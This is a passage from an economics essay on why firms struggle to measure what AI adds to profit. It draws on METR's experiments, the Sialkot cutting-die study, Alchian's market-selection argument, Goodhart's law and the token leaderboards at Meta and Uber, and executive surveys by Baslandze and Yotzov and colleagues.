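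Few firms have even a thousand comparable branches or teams on which to test AI, whereas an advertiser can randomise over a million people. In other ways, AI may be easier to measure than advertising. An advert costs a few cents per person, while heavy users of AI spend hundreds of dollars per employee per month, so AI needs a large effect to pay for itself. A loan officer's weekly output also varies less than a shopper's purchases. Waiting longer for results may not solve the problem of small samples, because although AI's benefits may come only after staff have learned to use it, more other things will also change in the meantime.

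Published accounts are even weaker evidence. Peck cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to US companies outside the technology sector. In Slok's data, revenue per worker and profit margins are flat at large listed US companies other than the seven technology giants. Margins could be flat because AI did nothing, or because it cut costs and competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers.

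### When nobody works without AI

An experiment needs a group that works without AI, and such groups are becoming hard to find. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with newer tools. The 57 programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

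In this experiment, returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, METR (2026) reports. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because of who and what was missing. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made participants less willing to do without AI.)

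Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 90% on the other four, an average saving of 42%. If the programmer leaves those four out of the experiment, it will measure a saving of 10%. This is why METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true effect.

METR has since tried other methods. It used an AI model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions would have taken without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports estimated time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times for seven of METR's technical staff, and treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of respondents' work by between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff gave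 the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far such guesses had been from measured results in the past. These figures cover different people and tasks, so they needn't agree, but none has a comparison group, and a finance chief could use them to justify almost any AI budget.

A company has more power over its employees than METR has over volunteers, and it could order half of its teams to stop using AI for a month. But after two years with AI, those teams may have forgotten the old procedures or left vacancies unfilled. The test would show what the company would lose by cancelling AI now, which is the right figure for deciding whether to renew a contract but isn't what AI has added to profit since the company bought it. The company can best measure that during the rollout, but only if some teams get AI before others.

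### Scattered costs and staff who keep quiet

The executive at the dinner had a single figure for the bill. In many large firms, licences might be in the technology budget, tokens in the cloud computing bill and training in the human resources budget, while the time people spend checking AI output is part of every department's payroll and isn't recorded separately. If the firm treats most of this as day-to-day expense, its books contain no AI asset to compare with later earnings. Suppose the visible bill is $10 million, the hidden costs are $15 million and AI brings in $20 million. The firm would see a 100% return on the visible bill, although its return on the full cost is −20%.

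The people who know most about a tool's effects may have reasons not to report them. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes an unusually clear test of this among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where workers cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a cutting die that fitted more pentagons onto each sheet. It lowered total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins averaged 8%.

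In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, gave 18 others its value in cash ($300) and gave 79 nothing. They expected the 35 to adopt it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When the researchers asked why, the most common answer was that employees resisted. More than 90% of firms paid their cutters purely by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least at first, so it would reduce their earnings while the owner kept the savings on leather. Some cutters misinformed the owners about how useful it was. One of the largest firms in the area, which paid a fixed salary with a performance bonus instead, bought 40 of the dies despite having received nothing from the researchers.

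The researchers then tested this explanation. In September 2013 they split the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business into two sets. At each firm in the first set, they offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, about a month's pay, if they could show the owner that they could use the new die. Firms in the second set received only a reminder and an offer of another demonstration. Each set had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those in the first set had adopted it, and none in the second had.

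The numbers were small, but the difference was statistically significant. The median firm could have saved about $413 a month, enough to recover the $270 in bonuses within three weeks. Owners could also have counted the pentagons from each sheet, which is far easier than judging whether an AI system has improved a legal department.

Staff could understate or overstate AI's benefits. An analyst who uses AI to finish a day's reports by noon may keep quiet for fear of more work or a smaller team. Managers may have an incentive to exaggerate. A recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20–30% of their executive leadership because those executives "can't make the jump into AI". The recruiter's firm earns money from finding replacements, but if boards do act this way, executives have a strong incentive to report that AI is working. The experiment in Sialkot suggests that misreporting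 is easier to fix than the other obstacles, since a modest payment was enough to change what some owners learned.

### Ranking options instead of dividing the profit

Advocates of measurement can reply that a firm only has to rank its options correctly to choose between them, which doesn't require knowing AI's exact share of its profit. The bank can run both the AI and the new workflow without deciding whether AI earned $4 million or $8 million of the gain.

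This reply works well when the options differ as widely as they did at the online retailer that Fang and colleagues studied, where even a rough measure would usually have ranked the chatbot above better search. It also holds when errors affect every option equally. If every department overstates its savings by a third, the best project still ranks first, though it may not if only the most ambitious manager exaggerates.

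Options with similar returns are much harder to tell apart. In the bank's table, running both nets $1 million more than running neither, which is 0.2% of the bank's $500 million profit. Detecting a difference that small would take 40,000 branches per group. Choosing wrongly would cost the bank only that $1 million, so it could reasonably ignore the difference. But a noisy measure can hide large losses as well as small ones. If the bank's estimate of its return on AI were as imprecise as the median advertiser's, the bank could lose half of its $5 million AI budget every year without noticing.

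Where inputs interact, the bank also has to rank combinations of them. Suppose it must choose between the AI tools and a simple software upgrade that adds $2 million whatever the workflow. The upgrade brings in more under the old workflow, where the AI adds nothing, but the AI brings in more under the new one, where it adds $8 million. Lewontin describes the same pattern in genetics, where one variety does better in cool conditions and another in warm ones, so neither is better in general. Two inputs give four combinations to compare, but ten give 1,024, and no firm can test them all.

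Finally, a firm can't work out how much to spend on AI from a ranking of its projects, even a correct one. If all of the projects lose money, one of them will still come first. To decide whether to fund any of them, the firm has to compare the best one with doing nothing, which requires an estimate of what it would have earned without AI.

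## The case that measurement is unnecessary or misleads

A firm that can't estimate what it would have earned without AI may still use AI well, and competition may reward it for doing so. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) makes the general argument that markets select firms by their results. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whether the survivors were clever, ignorant or lucky.

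Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that everyone still driving will soon be on it. Those travellers will look far-sighted, even though they chose by chance. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded there can drive on, and traffic shifts to that road although no one has changed route.

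Good uses of AI could spread in the same way. Suppose 100 accounting firms each set up their AI tools on a hunch, and ten happen to find a setup that halves the cost of a tax return. Those ten can cut their fees and take clients from the rest, and the industry ends up using less labour per return even though nobody ran an experiment.

Alchian also warns against relying on surveys. Even if every employer says it doesn't adjust its workforce when wages rise, the firms that already use less labour will have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the average firm will come to use less. By the same reasoning, good uses of AI could spread even if few firms track what their AI projects achieve.

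The argument also casts doubt on whether careful measurement helps a firm. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits were to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful fact-gatherers. A firm that spends a year on a controlled rollout may lose to a rival that guessed right at the start.

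Mainstream economists value Alchian's article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article's origins. But Alchian made a weaker claim, that competition can select only among the things firms actually try, and the best of those may be far from ideal.

### What selection needs in order to work

Market selection can favor better uses of AI only if firms use it differently. If every accounting firm buys the same assistant and uses it in the same way, customers can't switch to a firm that uses it better. Boards make this more likely when they press managers to match their peers.

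It also needs differences that are large enough to affect a firm's survival, and a typical firm's AI budget is too small for that. Even a real advantage may take a long time to spread. If the firms with a better way of using AI increase their sales by a proportion g each year relative to everyone else, then:

ratio of their sales to everyone else's after t years = ratio today × (1 + g)^t

For these firms to go from 10% of the market to 90%, the ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. That takes about 24 years if g is 20%, 90 years if it is 5% and 440 years if it is 1%.

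Luck slows the process further. Suppose two firms' profits each vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 10%, and one firm earns 1% more on average because it uses AI better. In any one year, the better firm has only about a 53% chance of making the larger profit. It would take roughly 330 years for it to have a 90% chance of having earned more in total. Random variation therefore obscures small effects in market competition, as it does when a bank experiments on its branches.

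Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen are. Someone who met only the winners in those dozen pairs might mistake their luck for skill.

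Conditions also have to stay stable long enough for the better firms to grow, and for AI they have not. The price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, according to an index cited in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). A use of AI that was unprofitable in 2023 might therefore be profitable now.

Fast, harsh competition could drive out the wrong firms if good uses of AI lose money at first. Azeem Azhar, founder of the research newsletter Exponential View, makes this point about the productivity J-curve in the Excess Returns interview *Full Transcript*. A company whose AI pilots are about to pay off and a company whose pilots never will are both losing money today, so the size of the loss doesn't distinguish them. Either may fail if it runs short of cash.

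Imitation is much quicker than waiting for bad firms to close, but imitators may copy the wrong thing. Alchian expected firms to look for what successful companies have in common and adopt it, partly because following a convention spares managers decisions that would be "inexcusable" if they went wrong. Rivals that can see only how much a successful company spends on AI will copy the spending. But people who copy badly sometimes stumble on an improvement.

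Alchian's argument is more reassuring for the economy than for any one firm. Firms that happen to choose badly fail, and a finance chief can't plan to be lucky. A firm could instead learn by trial and error, but Alchian points out that this requires it to classify each trial as a success or a failure, which means measuring the results.

### What happens when firms reward the measure

Measuring can itself do harm. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. A company's heaviest token users may well be the engineers who have found the most uses for AI, so a manager can learn something from token counts. But once the company ranks engineers by tokens used, an engineer can move up the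 ranking by leaving an agent running overnight.

Rewarding a measure can be harmful even if nobody cheats. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides time between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks leads the worker to spend less time on the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. If they are essential and nobody can measure them at all, it may be best to pay no bonus. This helps to explain why employers often pay a fixed salary even when they could easily count part of the output.

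Suppose a software engineer works 40 hours a week, and each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before:

value of the week = $1,000 × √(hours writing code) + $1,000 × √(hours reviewing code)

When the engineer spends 20 hours writing code and 20 hours reviewing it, the week is worth $8,944. The company then starts to reward written code, so the engineer switches to 36 hours of writing and four of reviewing. The value of the written code rises by 34%, to $6,000, and a dashboard would show this as a large improvement. But the value of the reviewing falls to $2,000, so the whole week is worth 11% less.

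Token rankings are worse than this example, because written code is at least worth something in itself. Tokens are a cost.

### Uber and the token leaderboards

*The Pulse* reported in April 2026 that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies were deliberately inflating their token use to meet usage metrics, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing" (Orosz, 2026). *TokenBudgeting*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a dashboard called "Claudeconomics" that a Meta employee built to rank the company's top 250 users (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). The dashboard showed that staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that one person had used about 280 billion of them. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" and had agents do hours of research just to use up tokens. The dashboard closed two days after The Information,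 a technology news site, reported on it.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, went through the whole cycle in about eight months. It encouraged employees to use AI tools as much as possible, particularly Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ranked its software engineers by usage. By April it had spent its Claude Code budget for the entire year, as its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information. (Orosz says the money lasted three months. Huang and colleagues say four, and include OpenAI's rival tool, Codex.)

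On a podcast in May, Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, was asked about the connection between AI use and features that help consumers. He replied "That link is not there yet", Tom's Hardware's *Uber chief warns no link yet between AI tokenmaxxing and shipping* reports. He said Uber might be shipping more, but that it was very hard to conclude from the usage statistics that it was producing, for example, 25% more useful features. The difficulty he described is in attributing results to AI, and it is compatible with AI having helped a great deal or hardly at all.

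Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of AI spending a month, with exceptions on request. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* calculates that 5,000 engineers who all reached the limit would cost about $90 million a year, against annual earnings of $8.7 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Uber could have wasted all of that $90 million without competitors or customers noticing, so market selection would have been slow to correct the mistake.

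In early August, Naga said on X that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while its cost per token fell. Engineers could now see their own usage and hourly costs, and Uber had made better use of prompt caching, changed its default model and begun testing new models for efficiency. Naga said costs had fallen "not because we've restricted access", which is hard to reconcile with the spending limit unless Uber approved exceptions freely.

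Rogelberg notes that Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before, and the total bill can rise while the cost per token falls. Rogelberg cites research by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Together those figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

Cost per token is also easy to improve without achieving anything. If a team buys 100 million tokens at $10 per million, it pays $1,000. If it then adds 300 million tokens of pointless work on a cheap model at $1 per million, its average cost falls by two-thirds, to $3.25 per million, but its bill rises to $1,300. Nothing in Naga's account suggests that Uber did this. But the new measure is no more closely tied to useful features than the old one, so it did not supply the link that Macdonald could not find in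 May.

### Was the episode exaggerated?

Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis talked with more than 50 business customers by phone, on Slack and at an industry conference. They concluded that the stories about Uber and Meta reflected "poor incentives and lax oversight" rather than a shortage of worthwhile projects. Most of the companies capped each employee's AI spending, with limits ranging from $250 a month at a defence manufacturer to about $2,000 at the software company Workday and the payments company Stripe. At many of them, most employees spent far less than their limit.

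This is useful evidence of how common the problem was, though people who attend an AI conference are probably keener on AI than most. SemiAnalysis also sells investors a model of token spending that forecasts strong demand. SemiAnalysis's explanation supports the critics of measurement on the main point, because Goodhart's law is about poor incentives.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same retreat, namely that AI is not yet useful or reliable enough where it matters to justify its price. The leaderboards can't settle this disagreement, because if engineers were wasting tokens on purpose, a low return on those tokens is weak evidence of what sensible use would have earned. Companies also had other reasons to economise. The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026) cites reports that Google had limited Meta's use of its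 Gemini models in March because it was short of computing capacity, and that this was partly why Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently.

Employees have also found ways to game the spending caps. Huang and colleagues found that some develop their ideas in Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot, which is free to them and doesn't count towards their budget, before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex. This may save the firm money, or it may waste an hour of an engineer's time to save a dollar of tokens, and the budget report would look the same either way.

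### Why countable savings attract money

When AI lets a firm cut a $96,000 job, the saving is easy to measure because the salary disappears from the payroll. The gain from using AI to improve a product is harder to isolate, because sales also depend on prices, advertising and competitors' actions. A firm that funds only AI projects whose benefits it can document will therefore tend to cut jobs before it improves products. The documented saving may also be too large, because it leaves out any useful work the employee did that nobody recorded and the chance that the job would have disappeared anyway.

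Better statistics don't remove this tilt. Suppose a firm scores its projects with the formula that Kessler described at Amazon, which shrinks noisy estimates towards the average. Cost cuts and product improvements are equally good, with true returns that average zero and have a spread of $1 million. Trials of one project of each kind suggest a return of $2 million. If the error is $200,000 for the cost cut and $2 million for the product improvement, the scores are:

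cost cut = [1² ÷ (1² + 0.2²)] × $2 million ≈ $1.92 million

product improvement = [1² ÷ (1² + 2²)] × $2 million = $0.4 million

Each score is the best estimate the firm can make, so the firm is right to prefer the cost cut. But if it ranks many projects this way, cost cuts will fill the top of its list even though product ideas are equally valuable on average. To correct the imbalance, it would have to spend more on testing its product ideas.

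What companies tell investors does lean towards efficiency, though a widely repeated figure exaggerates how much of it concerns cost. Exponential View sorted the claims about AI's impact that S&P 500 companies made on earnings calls between late 2022 and early 2026. Business Engineer summarises the result as seven in ten claims being "about cost, not revenue", and gives this breakdown:

| What the company said AI had improved | Share of claims |
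|---|---|
| Cost | 25% |
| Time taken | 23% |
| Throughput (the volume of work completed) | 22% |
| Quality | 18% |
| Conversion (turning prospects into customers) | 7% |
| Revenue | 6% |

The "seven in ten" figure is the sum of the first three rows, and only a quarter of the claims were about reducing costs. Saved time may never lower a firm's costs, and higher throughput may mean more sales. Azhar says in the interview that Exponential View has not yet scaled the claims by size, so a saving of $1 million counts as much as one of $1 billion. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* quotes Exponential View's report, which describes companies' efforts as focused on efficiency and cost savings, "although the mix is changing".

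Firms may lean towards efficiency for reasons other than ease of counting. Business Engineer points out that a dollar saved adds a full dollar to profit, while a dollar of new revenue brings costs with it. At the accounting firm, which keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, saving $100,000 adds as much profit as $1 million of new fees at the same margin. AI may also be better at cutting costs than at raising revenue for now. PYMNTS's *1 in 4 S&P 500 Companies Can Now Prove AI Pays*, an article on research by the bank Morgan Stanley, reports that analysts expect 74% to 90% of AI's benefits over the next one to two years to come from cost efficiency. If they are right, the emphasis on efficiency in earnings calls may reflect what AI does rather than how firms count.

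### Close measurement and exploration

In 1991 the organisation theorist James March distinguished exploitation, which is getting better at what a firm already does, from exploration, which is trying things whose value nobody yet knows. The rewards of exploration are less certain and take longer to arrive, so an organisation that learns from results will drift towards exploitation, where it sees success first, and may end up very good at something that no longer matters. March added that improving average results while making them more uniform can reduce a firm's chance of coming first among many rivals, because that usually requires doing something unusual.

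The bank with 500 branches could fall into this trap even with perfect data. Its AI tools and new loan workflow raise profit only when used together, so if it tries one change at a time and keeps only those that raise profit, it will reject both. Alchian compares this kind of search to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its own rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

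Azhar uses the history of electricity to make a similar point about AI. The first factory owners to adopt electricity installed light bulbs and gained an extra hour of work a day. Manufacturers such as Henry Ford gained much more by redesigning production around electric power. A project-by-project review would have approved every bulb, even though adding bulbs could never have led to this larger gain.

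Some evidence suggests that tight control has this effect in practice. In 2002 the management researchers Mary Benner and Michael Tushman published a study of 20 years of patents in the paint and photography industries. As firms adopted more of the practices in ISO 9000, a set of standards for documenting and controlling work processes, a larger share of their patents built on knowledge they already had. This is a correlation, and firms that had already decided to concentrate on their existing products may have been more willing to seek certification. ISO 9000 also governs processes, not budgets, so the study supports the worry about financial measurement only by analogy.

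### Whether better measures would solve the problem

Advocates of measurement reply that these problems come from bad measures. A company that compared teams with and without AI would have had no reason to rank anyone by token use. The online retailer's experiment with its shopping chatbot showed that product improvements can sometimes be measured. The bank could test its AI and new workflow together, and any firm could set aside part of its budget for exploration and judge that spending by what the firm learns.

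One company in SemiAnalysis's interviews, a large US airline, has tried to tie AI spending to value. It allots each project a share of the project's expected revenue, and the token budget is part of that share. This is a clear improvement on a leaderboard, but the revenue is a forecast, and managers who want more tokens have a reason to overestimate it. With new software for tracking AI costs, the airline can see what each project spent, but not whether the revenue would have arrived without that spending.

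In 1994 the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that even good performance measures become less useful the longer they are used. Sometimes people improve until everyone scores about the same, and sometimes they only learn how to score well. Either way, the measure stops separating good work from bad, and the organisation needs a new one. On this view, Uber's mistake was its choice of measure, and replacing it within months was sensible.

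Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests keeping an imperfect measure for information but attaching little or no reward to it. A manager could use token counts to find teams that need training, or to notice an agent that someone left running, without ranking anybody. This works only if employees believe that the counts won't affect their pay or job security. If they suspect otherwise, they have reason to treat the number as a target, whether or not the company calls it one.

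## Do firms know today what AI does for their profits?

The best evidence of what firms know comes from surveys of their executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, two groups of economists asked thousands of executives what AI had done for their companies, and most reported small effects or none. Both surveys predate the AI models on sale today.

### What finance executives reported

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives, most of them chief financial officers, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. About four-fifths belong to the panel of the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million. About 59% of the firms invested in AI in 2025. The median firm spent only about $2,000 that year and expected to spend $35,000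 in 2026.

The researchers asked executives how their firm's use of AI had affected output per worker, revenue, total employment and other outcomes over the previous 12 months. Executives chose from ranges such as "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", and the researchers converted each range to its midpoint, in this case 3%. They counted "little to no change" as zero and left out anyone who was unsure.

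This gave them two measures of the same thing. One was the executive's direct answer about output per worker. They calculated the other from the answers about revenue and employment:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 3% and left employment unchanged, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 3%. It is also 3% if AI cut employment by 3% and left revenue unchanged.

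| Average gain in labour productivity due to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| What executives reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| What their revenue and employment answers implied | 0.6% | 1.8% |

A minority of firms account for these average gains. At least half of the executives reported no gain for 2025, and at least three-quarters gave answers about revenue and employment that implied no gain. Weighting the firms to match the US economy hardly changed the averages.

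Both measures are opinions, although Baslandze and colleagues call the first "perceived" and the second "measured". A finance chief can look up how much revenue grew, but has to guess how much of that growth was due to AI. The researchers see an advantage in asking executives about AI's effect directly, instead of trying to separate it from everything else that changed, but that works only if the executives have separated it themselves.

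The researchers support their panel by showing that its members forecast their own firms' sales, prices and wages well. This is good evidence that they know their businesses and answer carefully. But executives can compare a forecast of total sales with the real figure a year later and learn from their mistakes. They get no such figure for how much of those sales came from AI, so a wrong belief about it could last for years.

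About 93% of the executives surveyed gave a usable answer about AI's effect on output per worker in 2025, so at most about 7% chose "unsure" or skipped the question. Because the effect is so hard to isolate, many more would probably have been unsure if they were reporting only what they had measured.

The researchers asked about labour costs per worker and other operating costs, but not about profit. They found little sign that AI had changed either cost. The implied measure doesn't show profit either, because it starts from revenue and never subtracts what the firm paid for AI. At the accounting firm with $20 million in revenue, a gain of 0.6% with the same staff would be worth $120,000 a year. After paying $48,000 for its AI tools, the firm would keep $72,000, or less if the extra work brought other costs.

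Baslandze and colleagues calculate that extra capital, such as servers and software the firm owns, accounted for only about 15% of the implied gain. Most firms rent their AI through subscriptions, which count as running costs, not capital. The rest of the gain is total factor productivity measured from revenue, so it includes any price increases as well as more efficient work.

### Delay or overestimation?

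The gain that executives reported directly for 2025 was three times as large as the gain their other answers implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that revenue takes time to arrive and that some quality improvements don't show up in revenue yet. For example, a firm may answer customers faster this year and keep more of them next year.

The researchers' best evidence is that the average gain executives reported for 2025 (1.8%) is the same as the average gain implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. The two are also roughly equal in each of the four sectors the researchers examined. One would expect this if a gain in output turned into revenue a year later.

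However, the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. If they overrate what AI has done, they may also overrate what it will do, and the two errors could match by chance. Later surveys could test the delay explanation. If it is right, the implied gain should be near 1.8% when executives look back on 2026 and near 3.0% when they look back on 2027. If the implied gain stays near 0.6% while the direct answers keep rising, overestimation becomes the better explanation.

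Executives may be overestimating how much AI raises output per worker. At a firm with $46 million in revenue, a 3% gain is worth about $1.4 million a year. About nine in ten firms in the survey spent $300,000 or less on AI in 2025, so an executive who ticked "1 to 5%" was often claiming a return several times what the firm spent. Cheap tools can produce returns like that, but only if much of the saved time becomes output.

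Another reason is that, among firms that spent anything on AI in 2025, the bigger spenders reported no significantly larger gains for that year on either measure. Firms that spent more over 2025 and 2026 together did expect larger gains in 2026. This could be because big projects take longer to pay off, or because optimistic executives spend more. The researchers list optimism among the limits of their data.

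Part of the gap may come from the answer ranges. Suppose an executive believes that AI raised revenue by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, which makes productivity 1.5% higher. The executive would tick "1 to 5%" for productivity and "little to no change" for the other two. The reported productivity gain would be 3%, the midpoint of the range, while the gain implied by the other two answers would be zero, even though the executive's beliefs are consistent. The researchers repeated their calculation with the lower and upper ends of the ranges and still found the gap. But in this example, neither end would close the gap as long as "little to no change" counts as zero.

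Both answers could be right, because the direct question was about output and the implied measure uses revenue. If a firm's accountants each prepare 1.8% more tax returns but competition pushes fees down by 1.2%, revenue per accountant rises by only about 0.6%. The owners would be right that their staff had become more productive, but the firm would make little extra profit.

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and all of them probably contribute. The implied figure is the safer of the two for judging AI's effect on profit. It is more directly tied to money, and a gain that exists only in better workflows can't have reached the accounts yet.

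The reasons executives give for investing in AI don't fit well with the worry that firms fund whatever produces cost savings they can count. On average, executives rated production efficiency as the most important reason, followed by labour productivity and better decisions. Cutting labour and other costs came near the bottom. Firms that gave high priority to improving products, or to reaching customers, also had implied gains about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2025 than other firms that invested in AI.

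However, this comparison favours projects that win customers over projects that cut non-labour costs, because the researchers calculate the implied gain from revenue and headcount. A firm that uses AI to cancel $200,000 of outside contracts saves money, but its implied gain is zero because neither its revenue nor its headcount has changed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that product improvements earn more than savings do.

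### What "no effect" can mean

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Their sample is unusually good. Central banks run three of the four panels, and a university runs the Australian one. In the US and the UK, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and don't pay them. The researchers cite evidence that in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups, as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors.

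On average across the four countries surveyed, 89% of firms reported that AI had no effect on "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Yet 69% of the firms were using AI. Even if every firm that reported an effect on sales per employee was an AI user, about 84% of users reported none.

To estimate an average, the researchers counted a small effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. This gave a gain in sales per employee of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year.

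An executive could tick "no effect" on a survey for different reasons. One might have compared sales at offices with and without AI and found no difference. Only that executive has evidence that AI did nothing for sales. Another might never have looked, and a third might know that AI saves staff an hour a day but see no change in sales because staff spend the hour on other things.

For a typical firm, the gain from even a very profitable use of AI would be too small to notice. The median firm in the American CFO survey spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025. A tenfold return would have been $20,000, or 0.04% of the median firm's revenue, and ordinary changes in sales would hide it.

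The scoring can also push the average up. An executive who is fairly sure that AI helped a little, perhaps by 0.5%, can only choose the "small" category, which the researchers count as 2.5%. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from undetected gains, which pull the average down.

The two surveys' results differ more than Baslandze and colleagues suggest. They write that the surveys broadly agree, since both find small effects so far and larger ones expected. But in the US, Yotzov and colleagues found a productivity gain of 0.24% over three years, while Baslandze and colleagues found an implied gain of 0.6% in the last of those years alone. A three-year gain should be at least as large as the gain in its final year, unless AI reduced productivity in the first two.

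The accounting firm, with its $48,000 of AI tools, shows how much this matters.

| Survey answer applied to the accounting firm | Gain | Extra revenue a year with the same staff |
|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues, reported directly for 2025 | 1.8% | $360,000 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied for 2025 | 0.6% | $120,000 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms over three years | 0.24% | $48,000 |

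The tools bring in more than seven times what they cost if the first figure is right, but only about break even, before any other expense, if the last one is. Similar executives in the same country could have given any of these answers that winter.

Wording probably explains much of the difference. Executives asked about "output per worker" may think about how quickly people work, while those asked about "the volume of sales per employee" may think of the sales figures. The samples also differ, and the CFO survey recruited some of its respondents through professional associations and Duke's alumni network.

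Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 American workers the same questions. On average, the workers thought AI had raised sales per worker by 0.49% over three years, twice the American executives' figure. The two groups also disagreed about whether AI had raised or lowered headcount, which is one of the easiest things for a company to count. Workers thought AI had increased employment at their firms by about 0.3%, while executives thought it had reduced employment by about 0.1%.

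Executives expect much larger gains from AI over the next three years. In the US, they forecast that it will raise sales per employee by 2.25%, about nine times the gain they reported for the past three years. Nine in ten executives had seen no gain, so the forecast can't be an extrapolation from measured results. It may still be right, since the tools have improved and firms have had time to learn.

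Firms' answers may also have gone out of date quickly. In the UK, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the turn of the year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The surveys from the turn of the year are therefore probably more out of date for large companies than for the typical firm.

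### How many firms measure at all

Survey results differ even more on how many firms measure the return on AI. In *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025), 72% of senior decision-makers at large US companies said their organisation formally measured the return on generative AI. In the Version 1 survey of business leaders in the UK and Ireland, only 16% consistently tracked and reported the commercial outcomes of their AI projects.

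Most of this spread appears within the American survey alone, depending on which answers are counted. Korst and Puntoni's team surveyed 801 people online in June and July 2025, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees and $50 million in revenue. They asked to what degree, "if at all", the organisation measured the return on its investments in generative AI. The 72% figure includes only people who chose one of the two highest levels. Including everyone who reported any degree of measurement raises it to 93%.

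The researchers then asked those 93% how they measured it, and respondents could choose several methods.

| Method | Share of companies that measure at all |
|---|---|
| Employee engagement or productivity, such as clicks or hours used | 47% |
| Profit or loss specific to generative AI | 46% |
| Changes in employee performance after training | 42% |
| Effects of consultants' recommendations | 42% |
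| Throughput or efficiency gains | 42% |
| Time for new hires to become productive | 37% |
| Spending linked to business targets | 36% |
| Retention of new employees | 35% |
| AI use compared with that of similar companies | 33% |

The most common method includes proxy metrics such as clicks. Tracking profit or loss specific to AI is closer to what most people mean by measuring a return, and 46% of the companies that measure do this, or about 43% of the whole sample. The same responses can therefore produce a figure of 93%, 72% or 43%, depending on how much a company has to do to count as measuring. The 16% in Version 1 reflects a stricter standard than any of these, because it includes only companies that consistently tracked commercial outcomes and also reported them.

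None of the nine methods on the list compares teams that use AI with similar teams that don't. A company could tick all nine and never estimate what would have happened without AI. Some companies surely do run such comparisons, but the 72% figure doesn't measure how many.

The samples also differ. Large companies have finance and data departments that smaller ones lack, and respondents' jobs affect what they see. In the American survey, 84% of those in human resources and 80% of those in finance reported formal measurement. Korst and Puntoni suggest these departments are used to keeping records. Someone in human resources may also be describing how the company tracks training, while someone in operations may be thinking of output.

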